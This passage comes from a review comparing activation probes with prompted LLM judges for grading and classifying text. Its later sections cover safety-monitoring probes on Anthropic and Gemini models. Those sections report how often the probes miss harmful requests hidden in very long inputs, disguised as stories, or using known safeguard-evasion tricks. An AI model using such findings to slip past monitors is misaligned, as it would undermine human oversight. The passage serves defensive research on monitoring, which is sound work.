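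This correction beat the linear probe in all 16 combinations of model and task, by 3.5 percentage points on average. About half of that gain came from including the model's own logits, since the modules alone were 1.8 points less accurate. On yes-or-no text tasks, Tillman and Mossing gained almost nothing from combining a probe with the model's answer. Combining the two may help more when the rating is on a scale, but the image results don't establish that for text.

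### A probe or a better judge?

None of these studies compares a probe trained on people's numeric ratings with a leading current model such as GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5. That comparison matters because the developers of those models don't release the activations, so researchers often have to choose between probing a smaller open model and prompting a stronger closed one.

Results from different models in tests by Girrbach and colleagues give a partial answer. Expected scores from Llama-3.3-70B averaged 0.60 on the single ratings, and those from Selene-1 70B, a model trained for judging, averaged 0.64. The best probe on a 14-billion-parameter model reached 0.48, but it had learned from yes-or-no labels.

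The probes that Feldhus and colleagues trained on graded labels allow a fairer comparison. On sentence similarity, the task that suited probes best, Qwen2.5-14B's expected scores correlated at 0.908 with human ratings without using any labels, while the best of the five probes reached 0.902. Prompting a well-chosen model therefore worked about as well as training a probe on a few hundred human ratings.

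## Why do probes gain more when the task is to choose between two texts?

Probes gain most on benchmarks where a surface cue, usually length, separates the better answers from the worse ones. Prompted judges often do badly on these benchmarks. Probes barely improve on the judges' choices where length does little to predict which answer is better.

A probe's gain could have three causes. The judge's activations may contain information that is lost in its answer. Training on labels may fit the probe to the annotators' standard, which the judge's prompt did not include. Or the probe may learn a cue that predicts the labels in only one dataset.

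### A benchmark built to mislead judges

The pairwise experiments in *Opening LLM Judges* cover 50 open judges and eight benchmarks. The hardest is the adversarial part of LLMBar, where the answer that looks better is deliberately the worse one. There, the judges agreed with the human labels only 45.6% of the time, and 36 of them did worse than guessing, even though the researchers showed them every pair in both orders and averaged the results. On LLMBar's easy pairs, their median accuracy was 89%.

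The researchers then trained two small probes on each judge, using activations from the position just before its answer. The *lens probe* gets one number per layer, which shows how strongly the model would favour an answer if its output step came right after that layer. The *activation probe* gets the activations themselves, compressed to 48 numbers. Both learned from human labels on some of the LLMBar pairs and predicted the rest. The lens probe was right 75.8% of the time and the activation probe 84.6%.

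Part of the gain comes from a shortcut. Always choosing the shorter answer gets 79.9% of the pairs right, and a probe can learn that rule from the labels. The researchers used regression to remove the influence of nine surface features, including length, position and formatting, before training the probes. The activation probe's accuracy fell to 68.6%, compared with 50.7% for shuffled labels, and its lead over the judges shrank from 39 points to 23. On a subset balanced for length, a probe scored 68.4% and the judges 48.2%, so the remaining gap isn't just a product of the regression.

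Cues that the researchers didn't measure could still account for some of the gain. LLMBar's wrong answers are deceptive by design, and a probe trained on some of them may learn to recognise the rest. The result also requires labels. When the researchers applied the judges' own output step to every layer and averaged the results without training, accuracy was only 46.1%.

### When length predicts the right answer

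The researchers trained a classifier on answer length alone to find out where probes help. Its accuracy on held-out pairs is the benchmark's *surface-confound score*. A score of 0.5 means length doesn't help predict the label, and a score of 0.96 means length almost determines it. The table gives this score as a percentage, followed by the average accuracy of the 50 judges and their probes.

| Benchmark | Length only | Judge, one order | Judge, both orders | Lens probe | Activation probe |
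|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | 96% | 62.0% | 68.4% | 84.0% | 90.7% |
| LLMBar, adversarial | 80% | 48.3% | 45.6% | 75.8% | 84.6% |
| RewardBench, easy | 77% | 69.0% | 81.5% | 86.8% | 87.9% |
| MT-Bench | 62% | 62.6% | 69.7% | 73.9% | 75.6% |
| Chatbot Arena | 59% | 56.6% | 61.6% | 62.3% | 63.1% |
| JudgeBench | 52% | 51.6% | 54.5% | 54.0% | 54.8% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 51% | 56.4% | 60.8% | 62.2% | 64.7% |
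| HH-RLHF | 49% | 55.1% | 58.2% | 56.3% | 55.5% |

The lens probe's gain over a judge that sees each pair once tends to be larger on benchmarks with higher surface-confound scores (Spearman correlation 0.90). The gain averages 11.7 points, but showing the judge each pair in both orders achieves about 40% of it without any labels. On the four benchmarks with the lowest surface-confound scores, the lens probe's results range from 1.9 points below to 1.4 points above those of a judge that sees both orders.

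The correlation is based on only eight benchmarks, but it stays between 0.86 and 0.96 when any one of them is left out. In a second run, the gains correlated even more strongly with the original scores (0.95). That run used the same benchmarks, so it shows that the measurements are stable but provides little evidence about whether the score would predict gains on new ones. The researchers suggest that probes are worth using when the score is above about 0.75, but recommend checking this threshold in new settings.

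The researchers interpret a high score as a warning that surface cues may be misleading the judge. But a high score also means that a probe can do well just by recovering length from the activations, and either effect would produce the correlation. RewardBench 2 is the clearest case. Its surface features alone predict 98% of the labels, and after the researchers removed the influence of those features, a probe beat shuffled labels by only 8.6 points. That suggests an accuracy near 59%, below the judges' own 68.4%. The comparison puts the probe at a disadvantage, because removing features that predict nearly every label probably also removes real information about quality.

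A low score is also ambiguous. The judge's answers may already reflect everything it has computed, or there may be nothing useful for a probe to read. The second explanation seems to fit JudgeBench, where these smaller judges and their probes all perform close to chance, although Claude Opus 4.6 does very well.

The paper reports that the length-only classifier beats a probe on the two benchmarks with the highest scores, by 80% to 75.8% on LLMBar and 96% to 90.7% on RewardBench 2. The two probe scores come from different probes, and the activation probe beats the length-only classifier on LLMBar, with 84.6%. Still, it's fair to ask whether reading activations is worthwhile if counting words works about as well.

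The researchers reply that length predicts the labels on these benchmarks because of how the benchmarks were built. They add that a length-only classifier needs labels from the benchmark it scores and drops to 52% on JudgeBench, and that the probe keeps an advantage after the surface cues are removed. The points about labels and JudgeBench don't favour the probe much, since it also needs labels from the same benchmark and gets only 54% to 55% on JudgeBench. The advantage that remains without surface cues is the strongest reply, and it is much more convincing on LLMBar than on RewardBench 2.

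It's also unclear whether the two-text format itself helps a probe. *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (2026) tested this on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of paired chatbot replies with human preferences. A small network that scored each reply separately picked the preferred one 64.9% of the time. A network that was given both replies together did only an estimated 0.7 points better (95% confidence interval 0.0 to 1.4). Earlier versions of the paper presented evidence that the model stores preference as a comparison, but the current version withdraws it.

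The large gains in pairwise studies are therefore probably due more to benchmarks like LLMBar than to the pairwise format. The null result on rubric scoring can't settle the question, because the judges' own scores were useless there too.

### Information that the answer doesn't express

Some of the best evidence that a model's answers lose information comes from probes that need almost no labels. In *Improving Preference Extraction In LLMs By Identifying Latent Knowledge Through Classifying Probes*, Maiya, Liu and colleagues (2025) ask a model which of two texts has more of some quality, such as coherence. They fill in the answer as "Choice 1" in one copy of the prompt and "Choice 2" in another, and record the activations at the last token of each. The two prompts, called a *contrast pair*, differ only in the stated answer, so subtracting one set of activations from the other cancels most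 of what they share, such as the topic of the texts.

If $h_i^{(1)}$ and $h_i^{(2)}$ are the activations for pair $i$ with each answer, and $\mu^{(1)}$ and $\mu^{(2)}$ are their averages over all pairs, the probe's input is

$$d_i = \big(h_i^{(1)} - \mu^{(1)}\big) - \big(h_i^{(2)} - \mu^{(2)}\big).$$

Subtracting the averages removes the constant difference between the tokens "1" and "2" and any constant preference for one position. The supervised probe is a logistic regression on $d_i$. The unsupervised probe uses the direction along which the $d_i$ vary most, on the assumption that the largest remaining difference is whether the model's evaluation supports the stated answer. The sign of this direction is arbitrary, but a few labels are enough to determine which end means "correct".

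Maiya and colleagues tested models from four families, with 0.5 to 123 billion parameters. Three of their datasets contain human ratings of summaries or stories, which they converted to pairs, and three test common sense. The unsupervised probes beat prompting in every test but one, which used the smallest model, Qwen2.5-0.5B. The prompted judges' choices came from their probabilities, averaged over both orders of the two texts, so a cruder reading of the prompted answers doesn't explain the probes' advantage. Supervised probes trained on 5,000 labelled examples did better still, and improved more on summaries and stories than on common sense.

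The unsupervised probe isn't fitted to the labels, so it can't have learned the annotators' standard from them. It also doesn't seem to depend much on which dataset it is trained on. With Llama-3.1-70B, unsupervised probes trained on any of the other five datasets reached an F1 of 0.98 or 0.99 at picking the sensible ending to a short story. Supervised probes trained on the same five datasets ranged from 0.71 to 0.99, and their directions were almost unrelated.

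Maiya and colleagues also ran a stricter version of the LLMBar test. They fitted their probes only on ordinary pairs, so the probes couldn't use the adversarial labels to learn that shorter answers tend to win. With Llama-3.1-70B, both the probes and the prompted judge did worse on adversarial pairs, but the probes lost less accuracy on all but one subset.

Other experiments make it less clear that the model has a correct preference but fails to express it. When Maiya and colleagues removed a probe's direction from the activations at every layer, the F1 of the model's own choices on MT-Bench changed by between −0.01 and +0.03. The model apparently doesn't use that direction when it answers. The probe's task is also easier in one respect, because the prompt already contains an answer for the model to assess, while a prompted judge has to produce one. Asking the judge whether a stated choice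 is correct would be a closer comparison.

*Opening LLM Judges* reports a similar result for length, identifying a direction in the activations that carries the judges' preference for longer answers. Removing that direction eliminated the bias but left agreement with human labels unchanged. If the preference had merely been hiding a correct evaluation, agreement should have improved.

### A standard that only the labels reveal

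A judge can also be less accurate than a probe because it lacks information about what the annotators value. *JudgeBreak*, a 2026 benchmark, has 95 evaluation settings, including creative writing, summaries, safety, ten languages and 33 genres. Probes on Qwen3-32B chose the better text in 78.1% of pairs on average, compared with 70.1% for the best reward model (a model trained on human preferences to score texts) or a zero-shot GPT-5.4 judge.

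The GPT-5.4 judge was zero-shot, meaning that its prompt had no labelled examples, whereas the probes learned from labelled texts. The probes' layer was also selected by cross-validation, which requires labels. Selecting the layer improved the probes' accuracy by 8 points on average, as much as their entire lead.

The probes also won only 43 of the 95 settings, so large wins in some settings must make up for the others. The most extreme result was on creative writing rated by experts, where the probes reached 96% and the reward models only 11% to 15%. Reversing the reward models' choices would make them right 85% to 89% of the time, so those choices contain plenty of information about the experts' preferences, and a few labels would reveal the problem. The gap is therefore much better evidence of a different learned standard than of missing information.

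*JudgeBreak* also tested a GPT-5.4 judge with a prompt optimised by DSPy, a tool that improves prompts automatically. This reduced the probes' lead on some tasks, so part of that lead came from a poor prompt. The optimised judge still changed some choices when the order of the texts changed, and it trailed the probes on the hardest creative and specialised tasks.

A general warning about bias is less effective than a probe. *Opening LLM Judges* tested six judges on four benchmarks after telling them to ignore length and position. Their average accuracy was 61.7%, compared with 60.0% when they saw both orders without the warning and 68.2% for a lens probe with 256 labels. But the probe learned from labels showing which answers annotators preferred, and the warning gave judges no such information. In a related test, fine-tuning judges on 256 labels improved their accuracy on LLMBar more than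 a probe did.

### A cue in the dataset

Judging whether code has a security flaw depends less on taste. Wiryadi (2026), in *Activation Probes Surface Code-Security Signals that the Model's Output Misses*, trained linear probes on pairs of Python functions, each with a vulnerable version and a fixed version. The training pairs covered four types of weakness, such as SQL injection, where an attacker slips database commands into an input. The test set had 147 real vulnerabilities of other types, each fixed by changing a single function.

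The probe scores each function separately and is correct if the vulnerable version gets the higher score. The table compares the probe with the same model's probability of answering "yes" when asked whether the function has a vulnerability.

| Model | Prompt with reasoning first | With a few examples | Without examples | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devstral-Small | 53.1% | 45.6% | 48.6% | 66.9% |
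| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 55.5% | 56.5% | 49.0% | 66.2% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 56.2% | 49.3% | 50.3% | 63.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 57.8% | 44.5% | 43.8% | 61.2% |
| DeepSeek-Coder 33B | 44.7% | 35.4% | 33.6% | 60.8% |

The probe has the highest accuracy for every model, but its lead over the prompt with reasoning is statistically significant only for DeepSeek-Coder. An accuracy of 61% to 67% is also modest when guessing gives 50%. The models' written answers were even less useful than their probabilities, because they gave both functions the same verdict in 72% to 97% of cases. Comparing the probabilities breaks these ties, but mostly at random, so little useful information was lost when the model turned a probability into a yes or no.

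Part of what the probes learned seems specific to the weakness types in their training data. On a larger test that includes fixes to several functions, the two Qwen probes scored 76% and 80% on weakness types they had trained on, compared with 66% and 69% on new types. For the other three models, the difference was 3 points or less.

*A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model* (Cichoń and Dmitruk, 2026) reports a larger experiment on such pairs, using 1,000 pairs of C and C++ functions. Probes on six open models ranked the vulnerable function above its fixed version in 81% to 82% of pairs, while the models' written verdicts did so in only 50% to 57%, with ties counting half. However, most fixes add code, so calling the shorter function vulnerable is right about 90% of the time. The probes could have picked up on length, which makes their lead weaker evidence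 for reading activations.

Cichoń and Dmitruk then looked at 564 pairs in which the two functions had almost the same length. Across 67 models, the probes' median accuracy was still 78%, while a classifier that used only the frequencies of words and symbols in the code got 64%, so length alone can't explain the result. But the probes' median accuracy fell to 55% on 125 pairs where the fix had removed code. The probes had apparently learned to recognise code that a fix adds, such as a new safety check, instead of the vulnerability itself.

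The length-matched test alone would have missed this. The same concern applies to the 68.6% on LLMBar, since the regression removed only the nine features the researchers measured. It also applies to the Python study, because Wiryadi compares the probes with prompts but not with a simple rule based on length. If fixes in Python also tend to add code, the probes may be using length.

### Experiments that would separate the explanations

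Each explanation predicts something different when researchers change the labels or the texts.

| Experiment | The answer loses information | The labels teach a standard | The probe learns a dataset cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fit the probe without labels | The gain remains | The gain disappears | The gain usually disappears |
| Give the judge the same labelled examples | The judge improves little | The judge catches up | The judge catches up, but only on similar data |
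| Test on new pairs where the cue points the wrong way | The gain remains | The gain remains if the annotators' standard is the same | The probe does worse than guessing |

The test without labels isn't conclusive alone, because an unsupervised probe can still pick up a cue if that cue is the largest difference in the activations. Giving the judge examples is also limited as a test, since a prompt has room for far fewer pairs than the 5,000 that some of the probes trained on, and a judge that fails to improve may be poor at learning from examples. Wiryadi's few-example prompts clearly helped only one of the five models, but the examples came from different types of weakness than the test cases. It would also be useful to give the judge a written description of what the annotators valued.

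The code pairs where the fix removed code come closest to a test with a reversed cue. On most models, the probes did no better than chance on these pairs, but they didn't fall far below it, whereas a probe that relied entirely on added code should have. So the probes may have learned something about vulnerabilities themselves, but too little to be useful when the cue was misleading.

A researcher could train a probe on pairs of chatbot answers where the shorter answer is usually better, then test it on new pairs where the longer answer is usually better. A strong current language-model judge would get the labelled training pairs in its prompt, and the same annotators would label both sets. If the annotators also rated each answer on a scale, the experiment could show whether choosing between two texts favours probes at all, because the texts, annotators and models would be the same in both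 formats.

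## How many labels does a probe need, and does it hold up on new texts?

A few hundred labels can be enough to train a useful probe, and a few dozen can improve one already trained on similar data. The source of the labels matters at least as much as their number. Probes often become much less accurate on texts that differ from their training data, but labelling some of the new texts takes little effort and corrects this effectively.

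### Four uses for a label budget

A researcher with some human-labelled texts can put a few of them in the judge's prompt as examples, train a probe, fine-tune a small model, or fine-tune the judge itself. Full fine-tuning changes all of a model's weights. LoRA, a cheaper method, leaves each large weight matrix $W$ as it is and learns a small correction to it:

$$W' = W + BA.$$

A matrix with 5,120 rows and 5,120 columns has about 26 million weights. If $B$ has 16 columns and $A$ has 16 rows, the correction has only about 164,000.

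Putting labelled examples in the prompt seems to work best when there are very few labels. *Exact Degeneracy Under Balanced k-Shot Sampling* (2026) compared methods for sorting questions by type and news stories by topic. With two or three labelled texts per category, Qwen2.5-3B with examples in its prompt was far more accurate than two fine-tuned models, but its advantage shrank or reversed as the number of labels grew. Prompting was also the slowest method, averaging 49 seconds, while small classifiers fitted to a frozen model's vectors took less than a tenth of a second.

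Those labels are unordered categories. For ordered scales, Licht and colleagues compared prompts with no examples and prompts with five randomly chosen ones. On fear of immigration, the examples raised the Spearman correlation from 0.63 to 0.81 for Qwen2.5-7B and from 0.81 to 0.87 for Qwen2.5-72B. But examples can improve a model's ranking of texts while making its scores less accurate. On grandstanding, Llama-3.1-8B's correlation rose from 0.57 to 0.61, but its RMSE on a scale of 0 to 1 also rose, from 0.16 to 0.39. Choosing examples to represent particular points on the scale didn't consistently help.

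### Fine-tuning a small model on comparisons

Licht and colleagues also fine-tuned three models on pairs of texts that people had compared. The model gives each text $x$ a score $r(x)$, and training minimises

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x_h) - r(x_l)\big),$$

where $x_h$ is the text that people chose over $x_l$. This loss falls as the chosen text's score rises above the other's. The finished model scores one text at a time, so new texts don't need to be compared with anything.

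The table shows Spearman correlations with the human scale, by number of training pairs. DeBERTa and ModernBERT are small models that process text but don't generate it. The last column shows the best result from prompting a model for scores.

| Texts (all training pairs) | Model | 500 | 1,000 | 2,000 | All | Best prompting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fear of immigration (2,729) | DeBERTa | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
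| | ModernBERT | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.85 | |
| | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.83 | |
| Negativity of advertisements (6,760) | DeBERTa | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| | ModernBERT | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.87 | |
| | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.87 | |
| Grandstanding (32,308) | DeBERTa | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.66 |
| | ModernBERT | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.72 | |
| | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.70 | |

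Labels help most where prompting is weak. On grandstanding, DeBERTa matches the best prompt when trained on 500 labeled pairs and clearly beats it when trained on the full set. On the advertisements, where the best prompt reaches 0.92, DeBERTa never matches it. Many of the smaller differences mean little, because results varied by up to 0.10 between repeated runs.

The comparison somewhat favors prompting, because the last column takes the best of ten combinations of model and prompt for each dataset. A researcher who had to choose one in advance would usually do worse. But with 2,000 pairs, fine-tuning was still worse than the best prompts at getting the spacing right. DeBERTa's RMSE was 0.19 to 0.22 on the three datasets, compared with 0.13 to 0.18 for the prompts.

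A pairwise comparison is also a different kind of label from a rating. The 2,729 pairs on fear of immigration connect only 234 texts, so each text appears in about 23 comparisons. When Licht and colleagues instead trained DeBERTa to predict the numerical scores implied by the comparisons, it needed more data and its RMSE was less stable.

The closest evidence for ratings on a scale comes from Feldhus and colleagues, whose probes did well on sentence similarity after training on at most 400 rated sentence pairs.

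### The same labels for a probe and for fine-tuning

*Opening LLM Judges* compares a probe with a LoRA fine-tune on pairwise choices, both trained on the same 256 human labels. The table shows accuracy averaged over four judges.

| Grader | LLMBar, adversarial | JudgeBench | PKU-SafeRLHF | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's own verdict | 43.7% | 54.7% | 66.7% | 55.0% |
| Probe | 77.4% | 53.7% | 59.2% | 63.4% |
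| LoRA | 88.1% | 53.7% | 75.3% | 72.4% |

The probe achieved about half of LoRA's average gain, 8.4 points out of 17.4. But all of the probe's gain came from LLMBar, where a probe can learn to favour the shorter answer. On PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, the probe was 7.5 points less accurate than the unaided judge, while LoRA was 8.6 points more accurate. A probe trained on so few labels therefore needs to be checked against the unaided judge, using labels held back from training.

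The probe does better on average than fixes that only change how researchers prompt the judge. In the test described earlier, where a probe beat a warning about bias, a majority vote over five samples reached 58.1%, about 10 points less than the probe. The probe led these fixes by 17 to 21 points on LLMBar and RewardBench 2, but trailed them by 1 to 5 points on JudgeBench and Chatbot Arena. The budgets were nominally equal, but the prompts made little or no use of the labels.

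The paper reports one case in which a probe beat full fine-tuning. With 3,349 labels, fine-tuning lowered the accuracy of Mistral-Small-24B from 70.0% to 65.9%, while a probe reached 75.3%. The result probably reflects the training recipe more than fine-tuning in general. The researchers didn't tune the recipe, and most of the loss came from PKU-SafeRLHF, where LoRA had improved other judges with far fewer labels. They don't claim that probes beat well-tuned fine-tuning.

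However, the probe is much easier to store and swap. Its 41 weights take up 164 bytes, while the fine-tuned judge takes up 94 gigabytes.

### From invented conversations to real ones

A probe's accuracy on held-out texts from its own dataset is weak evidence of how accurate it will be on other datasets. *Opening LLM Judges* trained a probe on LLMBar and tested it on RewardBench 2, where it apparently did 29 points worse than the judge's own verdicts. Given the judges' average accuracy on that benchmark, the probe would have scored well below chance. It had probably learned a cue that indicates the opposite label in the new data.

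*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) studied a less extreme shift. The probe uses the activations of Llama-3.3-70B to predict whether a conversation is high-stakes, meaning that a mistake by the model could cause serious harm. GPT-4o wrote the training examples, and the researchers removed those that a simple word-counting classifier could identify from words like "trivial". They then tested the probe on six other datasets, including medical records, mental health discussions and people's attempts to get harmful answers.

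The probe's average AUROC on these datasets was above 0.91, about the same as that of prompted or fine-tuned models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. But AUROC covers every possible cut-off, including many that would flag far too many low-stakes conversations. With a cut-off that wrongly flagged 1% of the low-stakes conversations, the probe caught 43% of the high-stakes ones, while prompted Llama-3.3-70B caught 55%.

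Half of the test conversations were high-stakes, a far larger share than a real service would receive. If 1 in 100 were high-stakes, then out of 100,000 conversations the probe would catch 430 of the 1,000 high-stakes conversations and wrongly flag 990 others. The prompted model would catch 550 with the same number of false alarms.

McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues then continued training the probe on a few conversations from each target dataset. They report in their summary that 32 examples raised the average AUROC from 0.91 to 0.94, and 256 examples raised it above 0.97, better than prompted Llama-3.3-70B. The probe's chance of ranking a random low-stakes conversation above a random high-stakes one therefore fell from about 9% to less than 3%.

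The model and its activations stayed the same, so they already contained the information the probe needed. Training on the invented conversations had led the probe to weight some of that information wrongly. A change in the labelling standard is unlikely to explain the gain, because GPT-4o labelled the training and test conversations by the same procedure. Some of the gain may still come from cues specific to each dataset.

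The comparison with Llama-3.3-70B is uneven because its prompt included no target examples and the researchers didn't fine-tune any language model on them. Tillman and Mossing had found that some probes beat prompting without being trained on target examples. McKenzie and colleagues attribute the difference in results to Tillman and Mossing's training data, which was closer to the test data, and to their own more carefully optimised prompts.

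A probe trained on both generated and target examples did better than one trained only on target examples, even with 256 target examples, although the difference shrank as their number grew. It therefore makes sense to start with cheap generated examples and use human labels for the texts that need grading. The simplest probe, which averages the activations over all tokens, did best with small training sets.

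The probe still made some errors after the researchers filtered its training data. It rated a question about leaving through an emergency exit to collect a food delivery as high-stakes, but not after the researchers deleted the word "emergency". It also consistently underestimated the stakes compared with GPT-4o's labels, which AUROC doesn't measure. The study used only yes-or-no labels, so it doesn't show how many target examples a probe would need to predict graded scores.

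### Long inputs

A probe can become almost useless when new texts differ in length from those it was trained on. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (2025), Cunningham, Peng and colleagues tested several probes at Anthropic for detecting prompts that seek help with biological weapons. They trained the probes on about 70,000 generated prompts and compared them with separate classifiers of four sizes. The costs below are illustrative, because Anthropic keeps the details of its models confidential.

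| Method | Extra computation, as a share of the main model | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the average of all tokens | 0.1% | Below a classifier that costs 0.6% |
| Probe with a moving average | 0.1% | Between classifiers that cost 2% and 9% |
| Probe after an added question | 3% | Similar to the moving average |
| One retrained layer | 4.25% | Similar to a classifier that costs 25% |

The first probe did badly partly because it uses averaging, which dilutes a brief signal. The moving-average probe scores every token, smooths the scores over neighbouring tokens and takes the highest smoothed score, so a brief signal can still affect the result.

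*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) tested much longer inputs. The team trained probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, then hid such requests among large amounts of code. The harmless inputs in this test averaged more than 900,000 tokens. The overall error in the table covers nine datasets, most with short inputs, and weights false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks.

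| Grader | Attacks missed in long inputs | Harmless long inputs flagged | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average of all tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% | 6.2% |
| Linear probe, moving average | 1.7% | 13.6% | 8.6% |
| Attention probe | 87.9% | 0.0% | 3.5% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long inputs | 1.3% | 1.2% | 2.4% |
| Attention probe with short windows | 3.0% | 1.2% | 2.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, prompted | 55.4% | 0.2% | 3.7% |
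| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 6.1% | 0.7% | 2.0% |

The moving average, which worked well in Anthropic's study, catches the missed attacks here but creates false alarms. Because the probe uses the highest score in a text, longer texts have more chances to trigger it. If each of 900,000 positions independently had a one-in-a-million chance of triggering the probe, a harmless text would trigger it 59% of the time. The moving-average probe also flagged 75% of harmless multi-turn conversations about cybersecurity.

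Training on long inputs solved the problem but cost 22 times as much as training on short ones. The probe with short windows did nearly as well without any long training examples. It computes a weighted average within each ten-token window and uses the highest one.

The paper states that one probe outperformed every prompted model, but in its results Gemini 2.5 Flash had a slightly lower overall error than that probe (2.04% compared with 2.50%). Which grader does better also depends on the texts. The short-window probe missed 42% of attacks that another model had disguised as part of a story, twice as many as Flash. It missed only 2% of attacks that used known tricks for getting past safeguards, while Flash missed 9%.

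Few grading projects involve texts this long, but a probe trained on tweets could have a milder version of the same problem with essays. Testing it on some labelled long texts would reveal this.

### What a probe really costs

McKenzie and colleagues estimate that their probe needs about a millionth of the computation of a comparable language model, and Kramár and colleagues estimate that their probes need less than a ten-thousandth of the computation of a prompted model. Both estimates leave out the computation that produces the activations, because the main model has to process the conversation anyway to answer the user.

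To grade a stored collection of comments, a researcher has to run the model on each comment before a probe can use the activations. This costs about as much as prompting the same model for a one-token score. A probe can still save money because it may work well on a smaller model, and the run can stop at the layer the probe uses, which was layer 31 of 80 in the high-stakes study. Many probes can also use the activations from a single run.

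### A probe first, then the judge

A cheap probe can also grade the easy texts and leave the uncertain ones to a better judge. If the probe costs $C_1$ per text, the judge costs $C_2$, and a share $f$ of the texts goes on to the judge, the average cost is

$$C = C_1 + f\,C_2.$$

All three studies found that this works well. McKenzie and colleagues sent the conversations whose probe scores were closest to the median to a language model, then averaged its scores with the probe's. When the second stage was a fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, sending 40% of the conversations was as accurate as sending all of them. Cunningham and colleagues cut the cost of their largest classifier more than tenfold without a significant loss of accuracy.

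Kramár and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash check about 8% of inputs and got a lower error than with the probe or Flash alone. They also report a combination that beat Flash at roughly a fiftieth of its cost. Checking 8% of inputs would cost about a twelfth as much as checking all of them if each cost the same, so the two results may come from different settings, or the inputs Flash checked may have been shorter than average. The error bars are wide, so the lower error could be due to chance.

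Combining a probe with a judge can beat either alone if each is more accurate on different texts. Suppose a probe is confident about 85% of texts and grades 95% of those correctly, but only 65% of the rest. A judge is right on 93% of the first group and 85% of the second. Using the probe where it is confident and the judge elsewhere gives 93.5% accuracy, compared with 90.5% for the probe alone and 91.8% for the judge alone.

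| Grader | Confident group (85% of texts) | Uncertain group (15%) | All texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe alone | 95% | 65% | 90.5% |
| Judge alone | 93% | 85% | 91.8% |
| Probe, then judge | 95% | 85% | 93.5% |

Whether combining a probe with a judge saves money depends on the number of texts, because the probe needs training labels. Suppose the judge costs \$0.002 per text, the probe costs \$0.0002 per text including the model that reads it, and 15% of texts go to the judge. The combination then costs \$0.0002 + 0.15 × \$0.002 = \$0.0005 per text, a quarter of the judge's price. If three people each rate 500 texts at \$0.10 per rating, the labels cost \$150.

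| Number of texts | Judge alone | Probe, then judge, including labels |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | \$20 | \$155 |
| 100,000 | \$200 | \$200 |
| 1,000,000 | \$2,000 | \$650 |

With these invented prices, the probe costs less than the judge only above 100,000 texts. A more expensive judge or cheaper labels would lower that number. The \$150 covers only the extra labels for training, because any study needs some human labels to test its grader.

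The method fails when the probe is confident and wrong, because those texts never reach the judge. The first probe in the Gemini table would have classified nearly every hidden attack as harmless. Sending the judge a random sample of the texts the probe is confident about takes little extra compute and can reveal such errors.

Grading on a scale raises two further problems that none of these studies tested. First, the probe should predict a probability for each grade, because distance from a cut-off doesn't measure uncertainty about a grade. Texts with widely spread probabilities should then go to the judge. Second, the probe and the judge have to be equally harsh. If the judge scores half a point lower than the probe, the uncertain texts will look half a point less toxic only because the judge scored them. Averaging the two scores, as McKenzie and colleagues did, also assumes that they are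 on comparable scales.

### Probes that predict the judge's mistakes

A probe can also read the judge's own activations and estimate whether its verdict is right. Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating LLM Judges*, trained such probes on judges that reason before choosing between two answers. The probe outputs a probability $\hat y_i$ that verdict $i$ is correct, and training minimises the Brier score,

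$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (\hat y_i - y_i)^2,$$

where $y_i$ is 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one. A probe that gives 0.9 to a wrong verdict adds 0.81 to the sum, while a cautious 0.6 adds only 0.36.

The researchers compared the probe with the judge's stated confidence and with the agreement among ten sampled verdicts. The table gives the calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and actual accuracy, for a judge based on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. For example, a group of verdicts with 90% confidence and 70% accuracy has a gap of 20 points.

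| Dataset | Stated confidence | Agreement of ten samples | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training source, objective answers | 13.1 | 20.8 | 2.5 |
| Training source, human preferences | 12.1 | 22.6 | 4.7 |
| JudgeBench | 14.5 | 24.3 | 7.7 |
| RewardBench | 4.5 | 5.2 | 6.7 |

The probe also takes about a tenth of the computation that sampling does, because the judge runs only once. On RewardBench, however, stated confidence had a lower calibration error than the probe for all six of the main judges. Radharapu and colleagues explain that these judges tend to be overconfident, and RewardBench is easy enough that high confidence is justified. The probe was trained on harder questions, so it predicted too many mistakes. A small set of labels from the new benchmark could correct the probe's average confidence, although the paper doesn't test this.

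These probes learned from about 23,000 labelled comparisons. *Opening LLM Judges* used smaller sets to test whether a probe's confidence is a good guide to which verdicts to discard. The probe's confidence was a much better guide than the judge's own probabilities on LLMBar and RewardBench 2, but a slightly worse one on JudgeBench and HH-RLHF. Whether a probe improves accuracy depends on largely the same benchmarks.

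Predicting whether a judge will reverse its verdict when the order of a pair is swapped needs no human labels. Shaik, Villuri and Doboli (2026), in *Will the Judge Flip?*, showed four small judges 534 pairs from JudgeBench in both orders. The verdict reversed on 31% to 50% of the pairs, depending on the judge. On those pairs, the first verdict was correct about half the time, compared with 60% to 69% on the others. The researchers then trained linear probes to predict a reversal from the activations just before the first verdict.

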